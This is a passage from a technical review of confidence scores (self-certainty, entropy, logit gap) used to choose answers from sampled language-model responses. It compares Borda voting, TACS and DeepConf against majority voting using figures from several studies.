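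Kang and colleagues' February 2025 preprint and October 2025 NeurIPS version report the same figures for self-certainty and voting on these benchmarks. The later version adds results for perplexity on all four benchmarks and for the reward models. Its formula for self-certainty also uses the distribution after each token, while the preprint's uses the one before it. This hardly affects ranking, because the two averages share all their terms except the first and last. The interpretation changed more, since the preprint lists self-certainty's poor showing against voting as a limitation, while the conference version attributes it to "the complementary nature of different aggregation methods rather than a limitation".

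### Weighting votes by rank

Borda voting combines the two kinds of information. It takes its name from the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate gets points according to rank. Kang and colleagues illustrate it with six responses to the problem about the cost of 16 glasses, whose correct answer is $64:

| Rank | Self-certainty | Answer |
|---|---|---|
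| 1 | 17.13 | $12.50 |
| 2 | 16.94 | $64 |
| 3 | 16.36 | $64 |
| 4 | 16.21 | $50 |
| 5 | 16.13 | $50 |
| 6 | 15.87 | $50 |

Best-of-N picks $12.50, which has the highest score. Majority voting picks $50, which has the most responses. Both are wrong.

Another method is to add up the scores for each answer. The totals are 17.13 for $12.50, 33.30 for $64 and 48.21 for $50, so $50 wins again. The scores are so similar that adding them is almost the same as counting votes. The result also depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 15 from every score keeps the responses in the same order, but the totals become 2.13, 3.30 and 3.21, and $64 wins.

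Borda voting avoids this problem by using only the ranks:

1. Rank the N responses from the highest self-certainty to the lowest.
2. Give the response at rank r a weight of (N − r + 1)^p votes, where p is a number that the user chooses.
3. Add up the votes for each final answer and return the answer with the most.

With p = 1, the six responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. The answer $64 gets 5 + 4 = 9, while $12.50 gets 6 and $50 gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the correct answer wins. Other values of p give different results:

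| p | Votes for $12.50 | Votes for $64 | Votes for $50 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | $50 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 3.14 | 3.62 | $50 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | $64 |
| 2 | 36 | 41 | 14 | $64 |
| 3 | 216 | 189 | 36 | $12.50 |

At p = 0 every response has one vote, so the method is majority voting. As p grows, the top-ranked response gets a larger share of the votes, until the method gives the same result as best-of-N.

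On the MATH test set, the methods had these accuracies:

| Method | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average self-certainty per answer | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Best-of-N by self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority voting | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Highest total self-certainty per answer | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |

Borda voting with p = 1.2 was the best method for 64 responses, but it beat plain voting by only 0.7 points. Adding up the scores was almost the same as plain voting, as in the glasses example.

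The best value of p rose from 0.5 with eight responses to 1.2 with 64. As a rule of thumb, Kang and colleagues suggest 0.3 for up to 16 responses and 1.2 for 32 or more, and they recommend tuning p on a few hundred questions from the task. With the rule of thumb, Borda voting beat plain voting by 0.15 to 1.2 points in seven of the eight combinations of benchmark and sample size, and was 0.04 points behind in the eighth, GSM8K with 64 responses. Kang and colleagues also report 60.0% for p = 2 on MATH with 64 responses, but this may be a misprint, because their plot of the same experiment includes p = 2 on an axis whose lowest mark is 62.8%.

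Zhou and colleagues later found the same large difference between the two ways of using the score. With 256 responses per question, rank-weighted voting by self-certainty reached 79.6%, while best-of-N reached 73.9% on the same responses.

### Voting makes the choice of measure less important

If the choice of answer depends mostly on the number of votes, the confidence score used to weight them may not matter much. Kang and colleagues tested this in a single run on the hardest level of MATH, where plain voting was right on 37.99% of questions. The table shows the results of Borda voting with each measure at the two values of p they tried.

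| Measure used for ranking | p = 0.5 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 38.90% | 39.43% |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 39.35% | 38.75% |
| Negative entropy | 39.12% | 38.40% |
| Perplexity | 38.60% | 38.60% |
| Distributional perplexity | 38.14% | 38.14% |

The paper describes self-certainty as consistently better than the alternatives when p is well chosen. But this level has 1,324 test questions, so the gap between 39.43% and 39.35% is a single question. At p = 0.5, self-certainty scores lower than both entropy and the sum of squared probabilities. These results don't show that any measure is reliably better for weighting votes.

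The measures differed more when they were used to choose a single response. With 64 responses to each of the same questions, best-of-N reached 31.4% accuracy with self-certainty and 27.3% with length-normalized sequence likelihood. Weighted voting, which adds up the likelihoods of the responses that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, raised accuracy to 38.75%, close to the 39.43% for Borda voting with self-certainty.

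Kang and colleagues also ran a single trial with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, on the level 3 problems in MATH. Going from four responses to 64 raised the accuracy of majority voting from 83.6% to 87.6%, but raised that of best-of-N by self-certainty only from 83.3% to 84.1%. Borda voting reached 88.1% at its best setting, answering five more of the 1,131 questions correctly than majority voting did.

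### Why averaging the scores for each answer fails

Choosing the answer with the highest average self-certainty did worse than choosing at random among usable responses, even though averaging seems a sensible way to combine confidence and agreement. The method's accuracy also fell from 46.9% to 32.9% as the number of responses grew. Kang and colleagues note that an average may under-represent answers the model gives often. A simple calculation shows how this could cause such a large drop.

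Suppose that half of the responses to a question are correct and that the other half are wrong, each with a different wrong answer. Correct responses have a mean self-certainty of 17.0 and wrong ones 16.7. In both groups the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected values are then:

| | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the correct answer | 17.0 | 17.0 |
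| Highest score of any wrong response | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Highest score of any correct response | 17.5 | 18.0 |

Each wrong answer appears only once, so its average is the score of a single response. As the number of responses N grows, there are more wrong answers, and the highest score among them rises. The correct answer's average stays near 17.0 because its high and low scores cancel out, so averaging picks a wrong answer more often.

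Best-of-N compares the last two rows instead. The correct responses stay about 0.3 ahead there because their highest score rises too. Majority voting picks the correct answer most easily in this example, since with 64 responses the correct answer gets 32 votes and each wrong answer gets one.

### Choosing between programs

Two working programs for the same task can differ in almost every line, so there is usually no common answer to vote for. A confidence score can still be used to choose between them. Kang and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

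The paper compares self-certainty with universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all its responses and picks the one most consistent with the others. This method doesn't require answers to match, but all the responses must fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. In some of the maths experiments, they didn't fit for more than a fifth of the data.

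| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.1% | 52.1% |
| One sampled response | 18.1% | 52.1% |
| Universal self-consistency, N = 8 | 19.0% | 54.5% |
| Self-certainty, N = 8 | 21.2% | 54.7% |
| Self-certainty, N = 64 | 21.9% | 55.4% |

Choosing by self-certainty scored about three points higher than sampling a single response, for both models. Most of the improvement came from the first eight responses, and increasing the number to 64 added only 0.7 points. Universal self-consistency didn't help the smaller model, which may be too weak to judge its own programs. In one example, the model named a response without comparing any of them. For the larger model, self-certainty and universal self-consistency scored almost the same with eight responses.

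Self-certainty is most useful for tasks like this, where majority voting isn't available. The code experiment showed that choosing by self-certainty beats taking a single response, but it didn't test perplexity or entropy, so another confidence score might have done just as well.

### Choosing each step instead of the whole response

All of these methods compare finished responses. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) used self-certainty to choose each step while the model was still writing. The model writes 2, 4 or 8 candidates for the next step. A step usually ends at a blank line and has between 5 and 300 tokens. The software adds the candidate with the highest average self-certainty to the text, then repeats the process until the model gives a final answer or reaches 40 steps.

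They tested five small models: Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-Instruct with 1 and 3 billion. The questions were 500 competition problems from MATH and 100 problems from GSM8K, with the GSM8K problems asked in both English and Danish. Writing k candidates at every step takes roughly as many tokens as writing k whole responses, so they compared the method with majority voting over 2, 4 or 8 responses.

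Legrand and colleagues write that their method consistently matched or outperformed both greedy decoding and majority voting on MATH, but in the caption of their main chart they claim only that it equalled or beat voting "in several instances". On GSM8K, it beat voting in most cases. They show these comparisons in charts and give no accuracy figures in the text, so the size of the advantage over voting is hard to judge. The models did much worse in Danish to begin with, and there the method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy to as much as four times that of greedy decoding.

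Voting is also a weak baseline with so few responses, and with two it is no more accurate than a single response. If each response is correct with probability P and a coin toss settles disagreements, both are correct with probability P². Exactly one is correct with probability 2P(1 − P), and the coin toss then picks the correct one half the time. The total is P² + P(1 − P) = P, the same as for one response. A method that beats two-response voting has therefore only beaten a single sampled response. The paper doesn't compare the methods at 32 or 64 responses, where voting was strongest in the experiments by Kang and colleagues.

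The results on when to choose are more informative. In runs without selection, responses that ended correctly had higher self-certainty from the first steps onwards. Incorrect responses often reached the maximum length while their self-certainty fell. Easy questions could produce some of this difference, as with the earlier histogram. When the method selected steps, the chosen candidate's advantage over the alternatives shrank as the response went on, and it shrank more in responses that ended correctly.

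Legrand and colleagues then gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 16 candidates per step on 100 of the MATH problems and varied the number of steps at which it chose among them. Accuracy was highest when selection stopped within the first five steps, and selecting at every step lowered it. They later used 16 candidates over the first three steps for all five models. Because they picked this setting using questions from the same test set, those later results may be slightly too favourable.

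They attribute the decline to over-optimization, in which repeated selection for confidence leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning. Picking the best of 16 candidates up to 40 times in a row selects for self-certainty much more strongly than picking one finished response out of 64. Entropy and perplexity had stopped helping by 64 responses in the earlier experiments, and self-certainty may have a similar limit that those experiments didn't reach.

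## Telling right answers from wrong, or easy questions from hard

Zhou and colleagues tested four confidence scores separately from any selection method, computing them for the same large set of responses and comparing each with the correctness labels. On average, all four separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. Average entropy was barely better than chance at choosing between answers to the same question.

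### Four scores for the same responses

The five models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B from Google, and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. All have open weights and write out long reasoning before they answer. Sixty of the questions came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition for school students. The other 198 came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 512 times, at a top-p of 0.95. After the removal of about 3% of the responses, which had no usable answer, 641,173 remained.

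Zhou and colleagues used four scores: token confidence (which they call self-certainty), negative entropy, the logit gap and the log-probability of the most likely token. They used only the top twenty tokens at each position and averaged each score over the whole response.

Of these four, maximum log-probability is the closest to sequence likelihood. Unlike likelihood, it doesn't fall where the model writes an improbable token.

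| Score | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.125 (0.083 to 0.168) |
| Token confidence | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.119 (0.076 to 0.161) |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 | 0.132 (0.089 to 0.176) |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.131 (0.089 to 0.174) |

Each figure is an equally weighted average over 15 combinations of model and dataset, so the 30 questions of one AIME edition count as much as the 198 science questions. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question are compared, token confidence is higher for the right one about 61 or 62 times in 100, while choosing by entropy gives the right one about 53 times.

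The C-index was higher than the within-question AUROC for every score in every combination, 60 comparisons in all. Many of the differences were imprecise, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 comparisons.

The low figure for maximum log-probability doesn't show how well likelihood itself works. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that likelihood ranked 59.0% of same-question pairs correctly, with every pair weighted equally. With the same weighting, maximum log-probability ranks 50.7% correctly in Zhou and colleagues' data. But Taubenfeld and colleagues used older models that don't produce long reasoning, and their questions included grade-school maths, so the gap could come from the models and tasks as easily as from the scores.

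### The results depend heavily on the model

| Model | Token confidence, within | Entropy, within | Token confidence, cross | Entropy, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.499 | 0.752 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.482 | 0.728 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.632 |

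For GPT-OSS-20B, none of the four scores did much better than chance at ranking answers to the same question, with results from 0.508 to 0.529. For Gemma 4-E4B, all four did fairly well, and entropy did slightly better than token confidence. For the two Qwen models, token confidence provided useful information but entropy provided almost none.

The type of question mattered too. Token confidence ranked answers better on the two AIME sets (0.623 and 0.638) than on the science questions (0.583), while entropy did better on the science questions (0.547) than on AIME (0.522 and 0.526). If a score works on one model and one benchmark, there is therefore little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

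The number of tokens in the calculation mattered less, and had little effect on the average scores beyond about ten. Zhou and colleagues varied the competitor in the logit gap from the third most likely token to the hundredth, using a separate set of responses. By the eleventh token, the average within-question AUROC had risen from 0.614 to 0.625 and the C-index from 0.738 to 0.757. The AUROC then stayed almost level, while the C-index reached 0.764 at the hundredth token. A hundred tokens is still a tiny part of the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show how well full self-certainty would have done.

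### Inside a pooled AUROC of 0.8

The logit gap's pooled AUROC of 0.799 overstates how well it separates right from wrong responses to the same question. In pairs of one right and one wrong response, the right one had the higher score 80.1% of the time when the responses came from different questions, but only 58.3% of the time when they came from the same question.

Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total, so the average is almost entirely theirs:

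0.9905 × 0.801 + 0.0095 × 0.583 = 0.799.

The same-question pairs hardly affect the pooled figure, which would have been 0.803 if the score had ranked all of them correctly and 0.793 if it had ranked all of them wrongly.

The C-index uses the mean score of hundreds of responses to each question, which removes much of the random variation between responses. This averaging alone does not explain why the within-question results are weaker, because the logit gap also ranks different-question pairs well (80.1%), and those pairs compare single responses.

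The logit gap scores 0.583 on same-question pairs here and 0.615 in the first table. Both figures come from the same responses, but the first table's is an average with equal weight for each question, while the one here has equal weight for each pair. A question with 256 right and 256 wrong responses has 65,536 pairs, while one with 511 right and one wrong has 511, so weighting pairs equally gives evenly split questions more influence. The lower figure suggests that the logit gap does worse on those questions, which are also where a selection method has the most to choose between. For Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap fell from 0.568 to 0.498 and negative entropy fell to 0.422, so the wrong answer in these pairs tended to have the lower entropy.

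Bulut found a similar pattern in the internal activations of a small reasoning model early in its response. Among 22 mixed problems, nearly all the information about individual attempts came from three that the model seldom got wrong. In two of those three, the wrong responses were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. Rare failures like these look unusual and may be easy to detect, but when a model is wrong half the time, its wrong responses may look much like its right ones.

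Other kinds of confidence may do better on individual attempts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. The confidence that models stated in words separated them with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. Taubenfeld and colleagues, who compared attempts at the same question, had found only 56.1% for confidence stated on a scale of 0 to 100. The tests differ, though, because questions with the same difficulty score can still vary in other ways that affect confidence.

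### Leaving out the questions with only one outcome

The first table compares the two tasks on different sets of questions. Within-question AUROC can use only mixed questions, while the C-index also includes questions that a model always or never gets right. Those extremes are probably the easiest to tell apart, so Zhou and colleagues recalculated the C-index on mixed questions alone, which removed about a third of the model-question pairs.

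| Score | C-index, all questions | C-index, mixed only | Lead over within-question AUROC, mixed only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.740 | 0.666 | 0.051 (−0.007 to 0.112) |
| Token confidence | 0.733 | 0.661 | 0.046 (−0.011 to 0.105) |
| Negative entropy | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.076 (0.022 to 0.134) |
| Maximum log-probability | 0.659 | 0.606 | 0.078 (0.022 to 0.135) |

More than half of token confidence's advantage on the cross-question task disappeared, and the interval for the remainder includes zero. For Gemma 4-26B, the order reversed, with a C-index of 0.491 and a within-question AUROC of 0.573. That model solves nearly all the AIME questions by majority vote, so it probably has few with both right and wrong answers, and the interval for the difference is wide (−0.277 to 0.147).

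Whether confidence tracks difficulty better than it tracks correctness therefore depends partly on the range of questions in the test. If every question were of middling difficulty for the model, token confidence might predict difficulty and correctness about equally well, and neither very well. But someone deciding which questions in a normal mixture need more work has to recognize those the model always gets right, so the C-index of 0.733 is more relevant for that purpose.

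In these results, difficulty means difficulty for the model that produced the score. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, asked whether one model's confidence also indicates which questions are hard for other models. They used 500 questions from each of two collections of competition maths, and defined a question's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and that difficulty, where zero means no relation and one means that both put the questions in the same order.

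| Signal from one model | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to reworded versions of the question | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Spread of final answers over repeated samples | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Number of tokens in the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 |

Entropy was the weakest of these signals. Its correlation of 0.25 would correspond to ranking about 58% of question pairs correctly if both quantities followed a normal distribution. The correlation fell to about 0.14 among questions that the model itself had answered correctly. Solution length is just as easy to compute and did roughly twice as well. Zhou and colleagues' four-way comparison doesn't include length, so it doesn't show whether token confidence is any better a guide to difficulty than the number of tokens.

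### Digits, symbols and the ends of words

Zhou and colleagues sorted all 6.6 billion generated tokens by the characters in them to measure how much the scores depend on the type of text. The shares below are of that total, and the scores are averages over the 15 combinations.

| Type of token | Share of tokens | Mean token confidence | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-like text | 42% | 11.7 | 0.54 |
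| Formatting and punctuation | 23% | 15.3 | 0.24 |
| Mathematical symbols | 20% | 16.4 | 0.16 |
| Anything with a digit | 15% | 19.5 | 0.05 |

Zhou and colleagues found that word-like tokens had the lowest average confidence in every combination of model and dataset, on all four scores they used. Based on these averages, a response with ten percentage points more digit tokens and ten fewer word-like tokens than another would have a token confidence about 0.8 higher.

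A token's position within a word has a similar effect. Models split many longer words into several tokens, and the rest of the word is often easy to predict after the first piece. In two-piece words, average entropy fell from 0.45 for the first piece to 0.05 for the second, and token confidence rose from 12.2 to 18.2. Later pieces had higher average confidence than the first in all the combinations. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of token entropy in reinforcement learning, also found that low-entropy tokens are often word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions. Most tokens in its data had low entropy, and the few with high entropy often marked points where the reasoning could branch.

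This might explain why entropy did worse than token confidence. Multiplying the shares in the table by the means gives a rough breakdown of each average. Word-like tokens contribute about 70% of the total entropy and digits about 2%, compared with 33% and 20% for token confidence. So average entropy mostly reflects uncertainty about words, and many word choices don't affect the answer.

However, a further test suggests that digits are not the reason. Zhou and colleagues left out all tokens containing digits, along with a small group of unclassified tokens, and averaged the rest. Within-question AUROC rose slightly for both scores, from 0.615 to 0.620 for token confidence and from 0.532 to 0.540 for entropy, so token confidence kept nearly all of its lead.

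Other corrections for text type also had small effects. Keeping only the first piece of each split word or number raised within-question AUROC by at most 0.003, and it helped on AIME but hurt on the science questions. Averaging the logit gap separately for each of the four types and weighting them equally was more promising. This improved within-question ranking for four of the five models, by 0.009 to 0.023, and lowered it by 0.008 for Gemma 4-E4B. It also raised the C-index for all five, although the increase was negligible for Gemma 4-26B. Token type does distort the scores, but they remain weak predictors of correctness after the distortion is removed.

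### Difficulty shows early and correctness late

The average response was about 10,000 tokens long. To find out which parts contain the useful information, Zhou and colleagues kept the responses and labels the same and changed only which tokens went into the average. These are the results for the logit gap:

| Tokens in the average | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.723 |
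| Last 1,000 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Last 1,000, without the final answer | 0.628 | 0.733 |
| Whole response | 0.615 | 0.740 |

The score ranks questions almost as well after 1,000 tokens as it does at the end. Its C-index was 0.578 after 100 tokens, 0.642 after 200 and 0.691 after 500, and rose very little beyond 1,000. But the first 1,000 tokens contain no information about which response to a question will be right. Their within-question AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.514 for each of the five models.

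The first tenth of a response may not predict well whether its answer is correct, because the model may spend it restating the problem and trying an approach. A response that ends in a wrong answer may not have gone wrong by then. Bulut reached a compatible result in a test with a fixed plan. A predictor using each problem's difficulty label, topic and basic text statistics reached an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, including entropy, raised it to 0.85, and the interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.17. The test had only 17 problems, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

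Correctness is somewhat easier to detect near the end of a response. Of the window lengths that Zhou and colleagues tried, the final 5% of the response gave the best average within-question AUROC, 0.651. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a sliding window of 64 tokens, which keeps the amount of text constant, and also found the most information about correctness in windows close to the end.

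Part of this late text is a summary in which the model presents its solution after the private reasoning. Zhou and colleagues divided the summary into quarters and found within-question AUROCs of 0.537, 0.535, 0.568 and 0.621, from first to last. Scoring only the answer tokens gave 0.633, higher than averaging over the whole response, and for four of the five models it worked better than scoring either the reasoning or the summary. But the table shows that removing the answer from the last 1,000 tokens makes no real difference, so the answer can't be the only source of the information. Because the content of a summary also changes as it goes on, these tests can't separate the effect of position from that of content.

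Restricting the average to the end of the response helped entropy most. Its within-question AUROC rose from 0.532 for the whole response to 0.589 for the last 1,000 tokens, while token confidence's rose only from 0.615 to 0.626. For ranking questions, entropy's C-index was 0.708 over the first 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.664 over the whole response, which brought it close to token confidence's 0.717. Much of the difference between the two scores therefore comes from averaging entropy over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Part of the reason may be that a fixed-size window also limits the influence of response length.

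The last 500 tokens gave an average within-question AUROC of 0.638, but individual combinations ranged from 0.429 to 0.791. For Gemma 4-26B, the last 1,000 tokens did worse than the whole response (0.533 against 0.568).

### Sampling by early confidence, voting by late confidence

Zhou and colleagues used these findings to design a method they call Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling, or TACS. It works as follows:

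1. Sample complete responses to a question. Count a response as confident if its average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches a threshold for that model, which Zhou and colleagues set using a separate maths competition.
2. Stop when there are 32 confident responses, or 256 responses in total.
3. Rank all responses that have a usable answer by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens, and choose the final answer by Borda voting with p = 1.

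Early confidence determines how many responses the question gets. Every response counts in the vote, even if it missed the threshold, and is weighted by late confidence.

TACS was right 79.54% of the time and used 17.6% of the tokens that 256 responses per question would need. Majority voting over all 256 was right 78.71% of the time. Since the method changes two things at once, it helps to look at all four combinations:

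| | Majority voting | Votes weighted by late confidence | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 responses to every question | 78.71% | 79.71% | 100% |
| Number set by early confidence | 78.44% | 79.54% | 17.6% |

All of the saving comes from sampling fewer responses, which by itself lowers accuracy by 0.2 or 0.3 points. Weighting the votes raises accuracy by about one point, with nearly the same gain for either number of responses.

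Much of the saving requires no confidence score. Majority voting over a fixed 32 responses reached 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens. Setting the number by early confidence added 0.17 points and used about 40% more tokens. The two rules are often identical, because the median number of responses under TACS was 32 for every model, the minimum the method allows. Only 2% to 3% of runs reached the limit of 256 for the Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, and about 13% did for the Gemma models. A fairer test of early confidence would include a fixed 32 responses with late-confidence voting, but Zhou and colleagues' comparison of sampling budgets doesn't. If weighting the votes added a point there as well, the result would be about 79.3%, very close to TACS with fewer tokens.

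TACS compares well with Adaptive-Consistency, which uses agreement between answers to set the number of responses. Adaptive-Consistency stops sampling once the leading answer is sufficiently likely to win the vote. It reached 78.65%, slightly more than TACS's sampling rule with plain voting, but it used 36.3% of the tokens.

Most of the voting gain comes from weighting votes by confidence, and less comes from measuring confidence at the end of the response. With 256 responses, rank weights based on confidence over the whole response reached 79.45%, and using the last 500 tokens added another 0.26 points.

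The gain was also uneven. With 256 responses, it was 2.3 points for Gemma 4-E4B, 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, and close to zero for Gemma 4-26B and GPT-OSS-20B. The logit gap had its highest within-question AUROC for the three models that benefited, between 0.647 and 0.674 over the whole response, as one would expect if the score can improve a vote only where it can tell right answers from wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the average gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions. If one model gets one more AIME question right, the average over 15 combinations rises by 0.22 points, so the 0.83-point advantage of TACS over majority voting amounts to fewer than four such questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated each method on 128 random orderings of stored responses, which reduces the random variation from sampling responses but not from which questions are in the test.

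Giving hard questions more responses also has a limit, because extra votes don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. Bao and colleagues found a related problem when sending questions from a weak model to a stronger one. They compared several ways of choosing 10% or 20% of the questions, including token entropy, with their own rule, which picked questions where the weak model gave moderately consistent answers to reworded versions. In three of the four tests, random selection was the best alternative to their rule. In a separate analysis, they sorted questions into four bands of difficulty. The stronger model was more accurate than the weaker models by 33 points in the hardest band, 46 in the next and 31 in the third, but it was 6 points less accurate in the easiest.

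## DeepConf and the length of the response

Averaging confidence over a whole response can hide the place where the reasoning went wrong, and the average isn't available until the response is finished. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DeepConf to address both problems. DeepConf scores each response by the confidence of its least confident stretch or its final stretch, discards low-scoring responses and takes a vote among the rest. In the paper's tests, this raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over majority voting, and most of the gain came from one of five models. A later audit on a small model found that one of DeepConf's main scores mostly measured response length.

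### How DeepConf turns confidence into a vote

1. At each position, compute the token confidence from the k most likely tokens.
2. Average it over the most recent 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues call this the group confidence. The window moves forward one token at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap almost completely.
3. Turn the window averages into one score for the response. *Lowest group confidence* is the lowest window average, and *bottom-10% confidence* is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages. *Tail confidence* is simply the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.
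4. Keep only the responses with the highest scores, either the top 10% or the top 90%.
5. Let each remaining response vote for its answer, with a weight equal to its score.

Suppose a 10,000-token response has a token confidence of 15 everywhere except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it is 8, while another response stays at 13 throughout. The first has the higher mean, 13.6 against 13, but its lowest group confidence is 8. Fu and colleagues argue that such a drop matters, reporting that it often comes with words like "wait" and "think again" and that errors tend to follow.

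As with Kang and colleagues' summed scores, the weights in step 5 have little effect because the scores are so similar. If 55 responses give a wrong answer and 45 give the right one, the right ones need scores 22% higher on average to win. Taubenfeld and colleagues' confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC) uses larger weights. It passes the scores for a question through a softmax, so each response's weight is proportional to exp(score / T). Only the differences between scores then matter, and the temperature T determines how much. In the earlier example with the 16 glasses, T = 10 is close to plain voting and gives $50, T = 1 gives the correct $64, and T = 0.1 gives $12.50, the answer with the single highest score.

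*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes CISC's success to using confidence in a vote, where scattered wrong answers cancel out, rather than using it to pick a single response.

### The gain comes from filtering

Fu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-8B (a Qwen3-8B model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1), Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested all five on four competition maths benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025), and all but the GPT-OSS models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For each question they generated 4,096 responses, drew 512 at random for a vote, and repeated the draw 64 times. Majority voting averaged 83.0% accuracy over the 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the averages for weighted voting, with and without a filter.

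| Score | All responses | Top 90% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole response | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Lowest group | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Bottom 10% of groups | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| Last tenth of the response | 83.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| First tenth of the response | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Without a filter, no score improves on plain voting by more than 0.2 points. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of responses adds 0.9 points even when the score is the ordinary mean, and scoring only one part of each response adds at most another 0.7. Filtering by the score of the first tenth of each response lowers accuracy, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that early confidence does not predict which response is right.

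A filter this strict can change the outcome even if the score is weak. Suppose that 40% of the responses to a question are right and the other 60% share one wrong answer, so plain voting fails. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread and the within-question AUROC is 0.62, about 59% of the responses in the top tenth are right, and the filtered vote succeeds. But on a question where the AUROC is 0.38, the same filter reduces the share of right responses from 60% to 41%, and the wrong answer wins the vote.

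Filtering by confidence raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. With the tail score and a 10% filter, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, while Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. A separate comparison on the maths benchmarks used the best accuracy at any number of votes up to 512. Filtering by lowest group confidence beat voting in 12 of 20 combinations and did worse in the other eight, with changes ranging from −4.7 to +9.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions where confidence is concentrated on a wrong answer.

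Averaging their published accuracies for each model separately shows how uneven the gain was. These are the changes in percentage points relative to majority voting, with 512 responses and a 10% filter:

| Model | Whole-response mean | Lowest group | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +5.4 | +4.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
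| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.2 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four fifths of the total gain from the tail score and three fifths of the total gain from the lowest-group score. The GPT-OSS models gained little or nothing on average. This is partly because majority voting already answered most of the questions correctly, but Zhou and colleagues also found that token confidence ranked GPT-OSS-20B's responses barely better than chance.

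The best-known DeepConf result is for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 91.8% for a single response, 97.0% with majority voting and 99.9% with the filtered tail score. AIME has 30 problems, so the gain from majority voting to the filtered tail score is less than one problem. On HMMT 2025, accuracy with the same model and method fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

### Stopping responses before they finish

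Lowest group confidence has a practical advantage over the other scores because it lets the software stop a response early. Once any window falls below a threshold, the final score must be below it too. DeepConf sets the threshold separately for each question. It lets 16 responses run to the end and finds the score that would keep the top 10% (or 90%) of them. It then generates more responses and stops any response as soon as one of its windows falls below that score. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the number of responses reaches the limit.

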